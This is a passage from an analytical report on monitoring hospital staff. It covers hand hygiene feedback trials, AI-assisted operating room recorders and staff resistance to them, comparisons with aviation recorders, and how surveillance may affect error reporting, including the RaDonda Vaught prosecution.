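*Group Electronic Monitoring of Hand Hygiene on Inpatient Units*, the stepped-wedge trial in Ontario, is the stronger test of group feedback on hand hygiene. Each of the 26 medical and surgical units received a daily compliance rate for the whole unit, discussed it and chose its own ways to improve. Compliance rose from 29% to 37% within a month and reached 53% by ten months. After adjusting for similarities within units, the researchers estimated that compliance was 1.73 times as high with the programme as without it (95% confidence interval 1.47 to 1.99). Novelty is an unlikely explanation for the steady rise, because its effect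 would have been largest at the beginning.

### Named or unnamed, public or private

None of these studies compared named feedback with group feedback on similar wards. The Ontario units gained 24 percentage points without naming anyone, while the badge units, whose managers had individual rates, gained about 15 on average. The starting points and definitions differed, so these figures don't show that group feedback works better. But since a hospital can improve substantially without individual data, and people tend to dislike more invasive monitoring, it makes sense to start with group results and require a specific reason for adding names.

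Public display seems to help when the figures describe a group, but these studies don't support posting named scores. Group display works partly through embarrassment, and Today's Hospitalist calls the feedback "fairly ruthless". Small groups are a problem here too, because the boards reported attending doctors (the senior physicians) separately, and a 17-bed unit may have only one of them present at night. The hospital should combine shifts or job groups until no displayed rate depends on one or two people.

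A promise not to name people also depends on what the equipment can do. The board was anonymous, and the hospital told staff that it would use the cameras only to produce group data. It did not single out poor performers. But Farber told Relias Media that he could find the video of any individual and had done so.

None of the studies tested penalties separately from feedback. In the camera unit, individuals faced no action over their results, but the hospital judged supervisors on the unit's rate, and the supervisors pushed their staff to raise it. That pressure may have contributed to the improvement. It also gives supervisors a reason to focus more on the number than on clean hands, for instance by arguing over which events should count. Until someone compares feedback with and without penalties, hospitals can't cite these results to justify disciplining staff for low scores.

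### Immediate or delayed

A prompt at the door can change what a nurse does in the next few seconds, which a monthly report cannot do. Generoso, Casaroto and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of two electronic hand hygiene systems using real-time feedback*, found that immediate electronic feedback raised compliance in a Brazilian intensive care unit. In Geneva, the vibrating wristband improved how long staff rubbed their hands but not whether they cleaned them at the right moments. Levin and colleagues studied bracelets that gave immediate alerts in Jerusalem, where staff turned against the system because it was inaccurate. Immediate feedback therefore helps only if it is usually right and concerns something the wearer can correct on the spot.

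Technique fits that description well, because a nurse who can see which part of her hand she missed can clean it straight away. *Multimodal Assessment of Hand Hygiene Quality* reports a 2026 trial with 71 staff in three departments of a Romanian hospital. A device used ultraviolet light to show them how well they had covered their hands. As a separate check, the researchers took weekly hand samples and measured ATP, a molecule found in living cells and used as a sign of contamination.

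| Period | Average ATP reading | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, weeks 1 to 4 | 195.9 | |
| Feedback, weeks 5 to 8 | 148.2 | −24.4% |
| After feedback, weeks 10 to 12 | 154.8 | −21.0% |

About 86% of the improvement remained after the feedback stopped. This is more encouraging than the results from the badge units, perhaps because staff had learned a skill and did not need a reminder to use it. But the follow-up lasted only three weeks, and the researchers kept sampling hands during it, so staff still knew someone was checking. The study also had no comparison group.

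Longobucco, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Measured Hand Hygiene Performance After Automated Visual Feedback-Supported Training*, studied similar training in several Italian hospitals. They measured performance with a scanner, which is a less independent check than a laboratory sample because staff can learn how to pass a scan. Neither kind of study shows whether staff will clean their hands on a night shift when nobody is testing them.

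### The work around the technology

The camera unit's results held up better than those of the average badge unit. Farber says they did not decline in three years. But the published study had only 91 weeks (21 months) of feedback, and hand cleaning in the badge units had only just peaked by that point in their use.

Management may explain much of the difference. Donna Armellino, the hospital's director of epidemiology, received the results twice a day. If they dropped to 85%, she became concerned and encouraged the unit's leaders to act. The badge study covered dozens of customers, some of whom may have done little with their reports. Bradley Staats told RFID Journal that people may buy a system hoping it will make their problems go away, but that committed leadership matters more.

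Researchers have found it hard to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of this work. Starrett, Arbogast and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of a prospective intervention program with automated monitoring*, introduced group monitoring together with other improvement strategies on eight units at a US veterans' hospital. Their before-and-after study can't show which part of the program mattered. Wagner, Boyce and Parker came closer by comparing monitoring alone with monitoring plus vendor support or hospital-led initiatives, across 58 units. But the hospitals chose their own groups, and those that volunteered to run initiatives were probably more motivated from the start.

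A buyer should therefore budget for staff time as well as equipment. Someone has to read the results, go to the ward, find out why a rate has dropped and fix the cause. If nobody has time for this, more detailed feedback is unlikely to help.

### Effects on infections

Better compliance figures don't prove that patients get fewer infections. Armellino rightly argues that nobody needs more studies to know that hand washing is a good idea, but a hospital still needs to know whether its recorded improvement means cleaner hands at the moments when germs spread.

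The Ontario trial gives the most careful estimate. Transmission of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics, was 26% lower with the programme. The confidence interval ran from 47% lower to 4% higher, so the result is promising but could be due to chance. Transmission also fell in the unit with the cameras, but Armellino says there were too few infections and too many other possible causes to credit the monitoring.

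Genovesi, the BioVigil employee, makes the much larger claim that infections in 25 client hospitals were 47% lower in 2024 than before they installed the company's badges (95% confidence interval 35.5% to 58.4%). The interval reflects variation between hospitals but not bias. Hospitals that had given up on the badges would not be among the company's clients in 2024. Hospitals may also buy such a system after an unusually bad year, in which case infections would probably have fallen anyway, and they tend to tighten other precautions at the same time. The analysis can't separate the effect of the badges from these other factors.

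The pandemic makes recent comparisons harder still. The Emory hospital group began giving badges to more than 7,000 staff in early 2020, but the pandemic interrupted the rollout, according to *Variation in Hand Hygiene Improvement* (Steinberg, Overton and colleagues, 2022). *Relationship between Hand Hygiene and MDRO Acquisition* (Asrani, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) then examined drug-resistant organisms and *Clostridioides difficile*, a cause of severe diarrhoea, in 59 Emory units. The study used only samples taken for clinical reasons, which would miss patients who picked up a resistant organism without becoming ill. A hospital that measures success by infections should decide beforehand which ones to count and keep its testing policy the same throughout.

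### Before switching a system off

Hospitals should plan for the end of monitoring before they buy a system. Those that stopped using their badges typically did so after a year, when hand cleaning in the average unit was still improving. The 17-bed camera system cost about $50,000 to install, and monitoring each additional unit cost about $1,000 a month. A grant covered the installation, but grant funding is temporary. A hospital with money for only one year may do better to buy simple dispenser counters and spend the rest on people who can act on the results.

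A hospital could also save money by reducing monitoring instead of stopping it completely. Farber thought his hospital could audit far less often and get the same result. A hospital could test this by reducing audits in stages while keeping the group feedback and watching for a decline.

If a hospital does remove individual monitoring, it should keep anonymous dispenser counters running. It needs several months of counts from before, during and after the use of badges, and should divide them by the number of patients instead of beds. A short test can mislead, because the rise and decline in the badge units took years. *The impact of real-time computerised video analysis and feedback on hand hygiene* (Ghosh, Lacey and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial of a camera that assessed hand washing. The trial included a switch-off period, but it lasted only one week.

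Managers should tell their own staff why the hospital is removing the badges and what will replace them. Otherwise staff may assume that hand hygiene no longer matters. The hospital can also use the removal to find out whether continued attention prevents a fall in hand hygiene. It would remove badges from randomly chosen wards and let half of those wards keep their group results and regular discussions. Wards that still had badges would show whether something else in the hospital had changed.

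| Wards that keep group feedback | Wards that lose all feedback | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hold steady | Fall | Staff need continued feedback or attention, but not badges |
| Fall below their original level | Fall below their original level | Badges may have displaced staff's own motivation |
| Hold steady | Hold steady | The habit has lasted so far |

Few hospitals have enough wards to do this convincingly alone, but even a rough version would be more informative than collecting all the badges on the day the contract ends. The hospital should also decide in advance what would make it step in. It might decide that if dispenser use per patient stays below its original level for two months, the infection prevention team will return to the ward and group feedback will resume. It needs to set aside money for that response before the system's budget runs out.

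## Recording surgical teams: acceptance, silence and sabotage

An operating room recorder captures nearly everything a surgical team says and does, so staff have more to fear from it than from a counter on a dispenser. Surgical Safety Technologies, founded by the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov, makes the best-known brand, OR Black Box. The American College of Surgeons reported that 24 hospitals in the US, Canada and Western Europe used it in 2023. By mid-2024 the number was almost 40, according to MIT Technology Review's *What using artificial intelligence to help monitor surgery can teach us*.

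The research on these recorders concerns a real AI system, unlike most of the evidence on badges and dispensers. But most of the recorder studies are opinion surveys, and most respondents had never worked in a room with a recorder.

### From recording to report

Wide-angle cameras and ceiling microphones record the operating room. The system puts these recordings on one timeline with vital signs from the anaesthesia monitor and, in keyhole surgery, video from the camera inside the patient. Software can then count how often the door opens or people talk about something other than the operation.

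Hospitals decide how much to record. Stanford Hospital in California records around the clock in four operating rooms. Amsterdam University Medical Centres recorded only from the safety check before the first incision, when drapes already covered the patient, to the check at the end.

*Implementing structured team debriefing using a Black Box in the operating room* (van Dalen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of what happens after an operation is recorded, based on work in Amsterdam. The equipment removed personal identifiers and sent the encrypted data to Toronto, where deep-learning software flagged possible near misses. Surgeons and human factors specialists then reviewed the whole recording to correct false flags and find events the software had missed. Their report was too long for a team meeting, so they condensed it into a ten-minute video with written comments,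 marking good moments in green and bad ones in red. The software could not process Dutch and the specialists did not understand it, so the surgical teams were asked to speak English while they operated.

The Amsterdam teams were therefore judging the work of experts as much as the work of an AI system. A hospital that buys a cheaper version with less human review can't assume its staff will react the same way. It should ask the vendor how often the experts have to correct the software.

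Stanford relies more on automatic scores. *Why every operating room needs a black box*, a guest opinion from the hospital published by the AAMC, describes monthly reports in which AI rates how well teams overall carry out safety checklists and position patients. The hospital discusses the reports at quality-improvement meetings and can compare its scores with other hospitals' scores. Anyone on the operating room staff can also request a detailed review of an unexpected event. A nurse could use a review to show that she did nothing wrong, but a colleague could also request one that might show she made a mistake.

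The software blurs faces and distorts voices to disguise people. Ars Technica's *AI “Black Box” Placed in More Hospital Operating Rooms to Improve Safety* (2024) describes bodies that look like cartoons. This may hide staff from strangers but not from colleagues, because a team of seven or eight may include only one anaesthetist, and anyone who knows the work can tell which figure that is.

Administrators can also see the room number, the time of the operation and the patient's record number until the system deletes the recording after 30 days. They could use a staff rota to work out who was there. Christopher Mantyh of Duke University Hospital, which has recorders in seven operating rooms, told MIT Technology Review that staff get a sense that "Big Brother is watching".

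A hospital may still have material taken from a recording after it deletes the recording itself. Stanford has used its quality meetings to show staff a video of an emergency, and its monthly scores are useful only if the hospital keeps them. A hospital that promises deletion after 30 days should say whether the promise covers extracts, scores and written reviews.

### What staff expected

In at least five places, researchers have asked clinical staff about the recorder. Etherington, Usama and colleagues interviewed staff in Ottawa before their hospital installed one (*Exploring stakeholder perceptions around implementation of the Operating Room Black Box*). Gordon, Reed and colleagues surveyed nurses, gynaecologists and anaesthesiologists, also before installation (*Perceptions of safety culture and recording in the operating room*, 2022). Nippak, Ross and colleagues questioned the nurses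 on one surgical unit in Ontario (*Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)*, 2025).

The broadest survey, *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room* (Slosse, Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues, 2026), reached staff across France through professional societies, a union and other networks. Only *Interprofessional staff perspectives on the adoption of OR black box technology* (Campbell, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) studied a hospital that already had recorders. The hospital, in Dallas, had them in five of its 59 operating rooms.

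| Survey | When staff answered | Clinical staff | Response rate | Had worked with a recorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etherington and colleagues | Before installation in 2018 | 17 (interviews) | Not applicable | Not yet installed |
| Gordon and colleagues | Before installation | 43 | 45% | Not yet installed |
| Campbell and colleagues | December 2021 to January 2022 | 47 | 30% | 10 or 37 (the paper gives both) |
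| Nippak and colleagues | 2022 | 50 | 100% | 12% at most |
| Slosse and colleagues | 2023 and 2024 | 699 | 36% of anaesthesia staff and 22% of surgical staff who opened the questionnaire | 11% |

The French staff were the most sceptical. Of the 699, 59% said they would feel mistrustful working in a room with a recorder, and 82% feared that hospitals would use it for surveillance and control by superiors. Yet 81% also thought it would benefit education and training. Hospitals therefore shouldn't assume that staff who praise the training value of recordings are happy to be recorded.

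Gordon and colleagues found a warmer reception, with an average opinion of 3.81 out of 5. But 20 of the 22 nurses replied, compared with only 14 of the 63 anaesthesiologists, and the nurses were keener on average (4.15 against 3.43). Weighting each profession by its size lowers the average to about 3.6, but this is a fair estimate only if the 49 anaesthesiologists who didn't reply felt the same as the 14 who did.

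All 50 nurses on the Ontario unit filled in the questionnaire, so non-response was not a problem. However, the project's nurse champion handed it out at staff meetings, which may have discouraged criticism. Even so, 42% disagreed that the recorder could improve team communication, while 40% agreed. Nippak and colleagues still list team communication among the benefits nurses saw. The nurses were more hopeful about safety culture, where 58% expected an improvement and 28% did not.

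Only nine of the 50 wrote a comment, but several were blunt. One nurse thought staff could see the recorder "as a way to punish team members". Another expected that nurses would become "anxious and distracted" and that this could harm patients.

Asked to describe their concerns in their own words, staff in Dallas mentioned psychological safety 21 times, privacy 16 times and loss of trust nine times. One respondent wrote that the recorder "removes all trust and team building in an operating room". Physicians made 32 of these 46 comments, roughly in line with their share of respondents (30 of 47). They were clearly overrepresented only on loss of trust, where they made eight of the nine comments.

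It is unclear how many of the Dallas respondents had worked in a room with a recorder. The number is 37 in the paper's text but 10, all physicians, in its table. If the table is right, every nurse in the survey was predicting how recording would feel.

Nurses were often more favourable to recording than doctors were. In Ottawa, all four nurses interviewed expected the recorder to make behaviour in the operating room more professional, while many of the nine surgeons thought it would make people less relaxed or change how they treated each other. Nurses who have put up with a surgeon's temper may welcome a record of it. Nurses in France also expected recording to be more useful for training than the doctors they worked with did.

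Many of the Ottawa clinicians said they would take part because they knew and trusted the project's leader. That trust helps at the start, but it makes acceptance depend on one person staying in the job.

### After teams had been recorded

The Amsterdam project is the main study of people who had seen their own recordings. It covered 35 keyhole operations between February 2017 and January 2018. About two or three weeks after each one, the team met to watch the ten-minute video, and a professor of psychiatry led the discussion. The 81 participants filled in 151 questionnaires, and in 98% of these they said they would recommend the meetings to colleagues.

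The 98% is a share of questionnaires, not of people. The lead surgeons, a small group who took part repeatedly, filled in 33 of the 151 and said yes every time. One of the surgeons ran the project. The surgeons were also significantly more satisfied than the rest of the team, probably because the recorder was their idea. The Canadian and French surveys found the opposite pattern.

Everyone in the study had volunteered, and on average only about half the team attended each meeting. Van Dalen and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers were likely to be enthusiasts. They also report that few anaesthesiologists and nurses felt comfortable enough to join at first, but more joined as colleagues described good experiences, and some early sceptics became strong supporters. People who had attended more meetings gave higher ratings, although those who disliked the first meeting may not have come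 back.

Three people would not recommend the meetings. One was a surgical trainee who had attended a meeting that the senior surgeon pulled out of at the last minute. The other two were anaesthesiologists, for whom the recording was less useful because it began after the patient was asleep and stopped before the breathing tube came out. The hospital had chosen those limits to protect the patient's privacy, but they excluded the moments when anaesthesiologists have most to learn.

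The Amsterdam results show that a surgical team can come to value recording when its members volunteer, the hospital disguises their identities and an outsider leads the discussion. These results don't show how staff would react to a recorder that runs all day and sends scores to a quality committee.

### Unplugged cameras and refusals to work

The best-known account of resistance is a June 2024 article by the journalist Simar Bajaj in MIT Technology Review. According to a summary in the magazine's newsletter, people at one hospital, which the summary does not name, turned the cameras around or deliberately unplugged them. Some surgeons and other staff refused to work in rooms with recorders.

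This is credible journalism, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many cameras staff disabled, how many people refused to work or how many operations the hospital had to move. One person with a grudge could unplug several cameras. The refusals may be more informative to a hospital, since a surgeon who declines a room has to do so openly.

The evidence that staff stopped talking is weaker. Apex Anesthesia's *The OR Black Box®*, an article from a company that trains nurse anaesthetists, says staff fell silent during operations because they feared the microphones. It places the silence, the unplugged cameras and the refusals at the first US hospital to install the system, in New York, but names no source. The newsletter does not link the sabotage to New York or mention silence. Hospitals should treat this account as a rumour and check it before warning their boards about silent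 operating rooms.

Silence, such as a nurse keeping a doubt about a dose to herself, would matter more than a disabled camera because a hospital can't easily detect it. The only direct evidence comes from Amsterdam and is mildly reassuring. The reports there still picked up irrelevant chatting and loud music, which suggests that the teams had not become very guarded. But several participants said the recorder made them more aware of how they communicated, and there were no recordings from before the project for comparison. Nurses also complained that speaking English got in the way of their normal work, which may itself have suppressed some talk.

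At the hospital with the sabotaged cameras, surgeons took up to six months to get used to them. According to the newsletter, they did so because managers explained to them one-to-one how the system disguised people and deleted recordings. The explanations may well have helped, but opponents could also have given up or moved to rooms without a recorder. A hospital that records in only a few rooms should check who has stopped working in them before concluding that staff have accepted the cameras.

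In Ottawa, patients and staff could refuse to be recorded without touching the cameras. *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program* (Boet, Etherington and colleagues, 2021) describes four opportunities to opt out, before the operation or within 48 hours of it. People could read about the recorder on a sign on the door, and the team confirmed the recording at its safety briefing. To support recording in one room, the project team held 23 events with more than 200 participants over 12 months and recruited ten clinicians to answer colleagues' questions.

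How freely staff can opt out of recording depends on who is present. A junior nurse who objects at the briefing has to do so in front of the surgeon, so the chance to withdraw privately afterwards probably matters more to her. The hospital would also learn more about trust from the number of withdrawals than from a survey. Boet and colleagues set a low standard by counting the project as a success because the hospital installed the recorder and began collecting data.

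Secrecy can cause trouble even with more limited cameras. Danford (2024) describes a dispute at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where nurses were shocked to find cameras in the operating rooms during tense contract talks. The hospital said the cameras belonged to a system dating from 2008 and recorded only when staff switched them on during surgery. The dispute shows how a hospital can fail to persuade staff that cameras are harmless if staff discover them for themselves, though this system was not the recorder that people had sabotaged.

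### What hospitals say they have gained

In Stanford's best example, the nurses' needle count was one short at the end of an operation. The team searched the room, then took an X-ray, which showed no needle inside the patient. The recording later showed that someone had opened a packet during a shift change and nurses from both shifts had written it down, so no needle had been missing. The hospital then clarified who should record additions to the count.

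This is a convincing use of video, because two nurses relying on memory might each have insisted that the count was right. The video also moved attention from the nurses to the handover. But the X-ray had already protected the patient, and the case can't show how often the recorder would prevent harm.

Stanford also used a recording to study the rescue of a woman whose heart stopped during weight-loss surgery. More than 20 people responded, and the video let the hospital check who called for help and how quickly it arrived. Doctors at Duke use their data to see whether patients get antibiotics on time and to shorten the gaps between operations. Celia Divino, chief of general surgery at Mount Sinai in New York, is less sure that more data help. "How do you interpret it? What do you do with it?" she asked MIT Technology Review.

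There is much less evidence about patients' health. According to the magazine, as of mid-2024 no large peer-reviewed study had shown that the recorders reduce complications or save lives.

Some larger studies use the recorder to measure how well teams carry out the surgical safety checklist. Al Abbas, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *The OR Black Box*, scored teams' use of the checklist in 3,879 planned operations at 81% for compliance, 84% for engagement and 67% for quality. Riley, Etheridge and colleagues, in *Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance*, extended this kind of measurement to seven North American centres. No hospital could afford observers for that many operations, so the recorder is useful for research.

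Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *An operating room black box analysis*, linked the scores to outcomes for 4,581 patients. Patients whose teams followed the checklist better were less likely to die, left hospital sooner and needed intensive care less often. The study can't show whether recorders save lives, because every operation took place in a room with one. Teams may also rush the checklist when a patient is very ill, in which case the illness would explain both the poor score and the death.

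Slosse and colleagues cite a first-year analysis as showing fewer technical errors and communication failures during surgery with the recorder. But a hospital that relies on the recorder to count such errors has no equivalent count from before it was installed to compare with.

A hospital could avoid this problem by recording in all its equipped rooms, choosing at random which teams receive feedback, and counting errors the same way in both groups. This would test the feedback but not the recording. To test the recording, it would have to assign similar operations at random to rooms with and without a recorder and compare complications in the patients' records. Without random assignment, the patients in the two sets of rooms may not be comparable. In Dallas, for example, all five recorders were in rooms for robotic surgery, so the patients there already differed from other patients before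 surgery.

Grantcharov, who founded the company and owns shares in it, co-wrote the Amsterdam study, the survey by Gordon and colleagues, the account of the Ottawa project and all three checklist studies. van Dalen and colleagues disclose his shares and state that he helped produce the performance reports but did not design the study or analyse its results. Grantcharov is also a professor of surgery at Stanford and a senior quality officer for its health system, so the hospital in the needle story employs the system's inventor.

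Grantcharov is not an author of the other four surveys, but the Ottawa interviewers were preparing to install the recorder and the Dallas researchers worked at a hospital that had bought it, so not all four surveys are neutral. The French survey found the most mistrust, and its researchers had the least obvious stake in the product. Staff may also have found it easier to be frank because the survey reached them through outside organisations rather than a hospital that was about to record them.

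### How far the comparison with aircraft goes

The name "black box" can make people think of aviation, where recorders are routine, and many of the patients interviewed in Ottawa understood the system this way. But pilots accepted cockpit recorders under conditions that most surgical teams don't have.

A cockpit voice recorder keeps only the most recent sound, two hours of it on many aircraft. Nobody normally listens to it after an ordinary flight. After an accident in the United States, the recording goes to the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal investigative agency that does not employ the pilots. Federal law forbids the board to publish the sound and allows it to release only a written transcript of the relevant parts.

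Pilots also have some protection in court and from their regulator. Someone suing over a crash can obtain the recording only if a judge examines it in private and decides that a fair trial requires more than the transcript. The judge must then restrict who can hear it. Under its rules for airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration does not use the recording to impose a fine or take away a pilot's licence.

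A surgical team has a much larger audience. Even when nothing went wrong, the maker's analysts may watch the operation, followed by the hospital's quality staff and the team's own colleagues. This is closer to the programmes in which airlines study data from routine flights. Those programmes mostly collect measurements such as speed and altitude, not what the crew said. In many of them, only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot from the union, can link a flight to its crew. The Federal Aviation Administration has agreed not to punish pilots based on data from approved programmes, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

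At Stanford, staff are protected mainly by the hospital's promise not to use recordings for personnel decisions or to compare individuals. The hospital also believes that federal law keeps the recordings out of lawsuits. The aviation programmes have a written exception for deliberate acts, but Stanford has not decided what to do if a recording shows serious misconduct, such as someone speaking inappropriately to a colleague. Acting on the recording would break the promise to staff, but if the hospital does nothing, the colleague will know that it had the evidence and ignored it.

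Patients may want to use the recordings as legal evidence, which is what staff fear. Of the 132 patients in the French survey, 85% supported the recorders and 77% thought they would make professionals more accountable. Among those who had suffered complications, 70% supported using the recordings as legal evidence, compared with 47% of the other patients. In Ottawa, the project team consulted the departments that would handle patients' requests for their own recordings, so the team clearly expected some requests.

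A hospital can't give its staff the legal protection that pilots have, but it could copy aviation's use of a gatekeeper. Staff would choose one trusted person, and only that person could link a recording to the people in it. The hospital would also have to hide the room number, the time and the patient's record number from everyone else, because anyone with those details and the rota could work out who was in the recording.

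## Protecting error reporting and speaking up

Hospitals with good sensors still depend on incident reports. Michigan Public's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry* (2022) describes how Janie Harvey Garner, a nurse in St. Louis, once switched two powerful drugs and noticed only when she triple-checked at the last minute. A camera would have recorded her preparing a drug, but only she could tell the hospital that she had nearly given the wrong one.

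Staff can also report hazards before anything goes wrong, such as look-alike vials in neighbouring drawers, and they can explain why something happened. A badge system may record that a nurse missed a hand cleaning, but not that the dispenser had been empty since Friday. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) asked administrators at 34 hospitals about their reporting systems. The administrators knew the systems gave an incomplete picture of how often harm occurred, but kept relying on them mainly because they valued staff accounts of events.

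### Two opposite predictions

Monitoring might discourage error reports because staff fear that someone will match the reports against other records. Suppose a nurse reports that she gave a dose 40 minutes late. Her manager opens the badge log to investigate and sees that she also missed four hand cleanings and spent 25 minutes in the staff room, so she would have been better off not reporting the late dose. The fear has some basis wherever badges are linked to names. Location data can also expose an anonymous reporter. If a report describes something that happened in room 12 at 3 a.m., the log will show the few people who could have written it.

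Staff may also stop reporting events because they assume the system has already recorded them. This would fit Thiel and colleagues' argument that monitored people leave more of the responsibility to their employer. A promise not to punish anyone wouldn't prevent this, because these staff aren't staying silent out of fear.

Monitoring may instead make errors easier to discuss. A team that has watched its own near miss on video, as the Amsterdam surgical teams did, no longer has to decide whether to admit it. Records can also show that the fault lay in how the hospital organised the work, as Stanford's recording of the needle count did. A nurse who has seen colleagues cleared by a recording may be more willing to report her own mistakes.

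Both predictions could be right in the same hospital. Staff might report more of the errors they think a sensor has caught and fewer of those they could keep to themselves. The total number of reports could then barely change, even though the hospital would be losing the reports it most needs, which are about errors it would not otherwise learn about.

### What the indirect evidence can support

Nobody seems to have directly tested in a hospital whether monitoring staff changes how often they report errors or speak up, either with AI systems or with badges and cameras that don't use AI. The available evidence is indirect and concerns inspections, trust and underreporting.

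*Understanding the impact of supervision on reducing medication risks*, an interview study in Dutch long-term elderly care, comes closest to testing whether scrutiny discourages reporting. While the national health inspectorate was supervising these organisations, reports of medication incidents rose but the risks that inspectors observed fell. The researchers concluded that staff had become more willing to report. Outside scrutiny therefore need not discourage reporting. This is weak evidence about monitoring, though, because an inspector visiting a care home is very different from a badge that tracks one nurse all day. Some interviewees also attributed the improvement to a good working environment rather than to the inspectors.

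*Patient safety in the operating room* similarly interprets a rise in incident reports that followed a project to remove hidden hazards from surgery. The hospital had also introduced an electronic reporting system, so some of the rise may have happened because reports became easier to file.

Research on psychological safety better supports the general idea that fear suppresses reports. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson expected better hospital teams to make fewer drug errors, but found that they had more recorded errors, apparently because their members were more willing to admit them. *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety*, a review of more recent work, associates a lack of psychological safety with silence, underreporting and concealment. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, Smit and Peddle (2025) reviewed 16 papers and found that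 nurses feared blame and other repercussions for reporting incidents.

Most of this evidence is self-reported by staff. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) searched eight databases for studies that linked psychological safety to objective measures of patient safety, and found only nine. Researchers often measure speaking up by asking people what they would do. One questionnaire in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* asks nurses to imagine that a good friend on the night shift has given an antibiotic to the wrong patient, and to rate how likely they are to ask her to report it. Saying they would do so is much easier than confronting a friend during a shift. The research gives good reason to think that fear reduces reporting, but little idea of how much, and none of how much fear a monitoring system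 adds.

Other events can also reduce reporting. *“Just” Speaking Up Requires Increasing Psychological Safety* (Silva, Henricksen and colleagues, 2025) describes a children's hospital in Salt Lake City where event reporting and engagement with safety culture both fell between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic. A hospital that had launched badges in early 2020 could easily have blamed the badges for a decline that had another cause.

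National surveys show that many staff doubt they will be treated fairly after an error, whether or not anyone monitors them. In the 2025 survey of England's National Health Service, 86% of staff said their organisation encouraged them to report errors, near misses and incidents. But 41% could not say with confidence that it treated the people involved fairly, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026), a charity that campaigns on the issue. That figure probably includes people who gave a neutral answer, so not all of them necessarily expect punishment. In addition, 39% did not agree that they received feedback about changes made after reports, which gives staff a reason to stop reporting even if they don't fear punishment.

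A 2024 US survey of 284,036 people in 445 hospitals had similar results. AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores* reports that 64% of respondents were positive about how their hospital treated staff who made mistakes and how it learned from errors. But the federal agency AHRQ warns in its *SOPS Hospital Database* that hospitals submit their results voluntarily and do not represent the whole country.

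These surveys are good evidence of how common the doubt is, but they provide no evidence about monitoring. They can still help a hospital decide when to introduce it. A hospital whose staff already rate it poorly for fairness should address that before installing any system that records their lapses by name. Answers from England have hardly changed in four years, so a sharp fall at one hospital after monitoring begins would deserve investigation.

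### How much harm goes unreported

Reviewers who read patients' records find far more harm than staff report. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records*, staff had reported 2% of the adverse events that reviewers found. The paper cites an earlier study in which the reporting system detected 5% of the incidents that caused harm. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* reports that a 2016 review found a share of about 4%. These findings are strong evidence that a hospital can't use incident reports to count harm.

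The same study shows why hospitals should not replace reports with record reviews. Reviewers found adverse events in the records of 441 patients, while 348 patients appeared in an incident report, complaint or claim. Only 16 patients were in both groups. For the other 332 patients in the second group, a patient or member of staff had thought something important enough to report, but the reviewers had not counted it as an adverse event.

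Fear is only one reason for underreporting. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), investigators asked hospitals about harm that an earlier review had found in patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of 266 events in 154 hospitals were missing from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, and that it was unclear whether another 16% were. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and for 18% it was not the hospital's standard practice to record them. Clearer definitions might therefore produce more reports than reassuring staff would. However, these reasons came from the hospitals themselves, and few hospitals would volunteer that their staff were afraid to report.

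HHS OIG compares the 49% with 86% in 2012, but the 2012 figure counted events that staff had not reported, while the 49% counted events missing from both incident reports and other surveillance. Some of the drop may have come from hospitals finding harm in other ways, without staff becoming any more willing to report it.

Hospitals also investigated few of the events they did capture, and even fewer led to safety improvements. A monitoring system that adds thousands of flags could make this worse if the same small team has to read both the flags and the reports.

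### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

Many US nurses associate the danger of admitting an error with the case of RaDonda Vaught. On 26 December 2017, Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to fetch a sedative called Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into an electronic medication cabinet and found nothing, because the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She used an override, which unlocked many more drugs, and typed "VE" again. This time the cabinet showed vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She injected it, and Murphey died the next day.

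Vaught told the clinicians treating Murphey about the mistake that day. The hospital fired her about a week later. It did not report the error to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. The regulators learned of the error months later from an anonymous tip. In March 2022, a jury convicted Vaught of gross neglect of an impaired adult and criminally negligent homicide, a less serious crime than the reckless homicide prosecutors had charged her with. She had already lost her nursing licence, and she received three years' probation. The state did not punish the hospital, even though the state health department believed the hospital bore "a heavy burden of responsibility".

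Both sides relied on Vaught's use of the cabinet. Prosecutors treated the override as central to the homicide charge and said she had overlooked or bypassed at least five warnings or pop-ups. A state investigator testified that cabinet records showed Vaught had taken out Versed correctly six times before, as NewsChannel 5's *Second day of testimony concludes in trial for RaDonda Vaught* (2022) reports. Vaught had told the state nursing board that overrides were routine and that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 in three days. A former colleague, called by the prosecution, agreed that all the hospital's nurses were facing delays at the cabinets and could use overrides to avoid them.

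The log also shows that a pharmacist had approved the Versed order ten minutes before Vaught took out the wrong drug, which makes the override look unnecessary. But she could not find the drug because she was searching for its brand name. The log did not record that mistake in her reasoning, or that a trainee had distracted her. Vaught supplied those explanations herself, and the jury heard recordings of her interviews with investigators, so the kind of candour hospitals want in incident reports became evidence against her.

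She also told investigators that she did not enter the vecuronium in Murphey's chart because her manager said the new records system would capture it. She had already told the doctors about the error, but a nurse who relied on the same assurance after a near miss might not tell anyone.

### What is known about the effect on reporting

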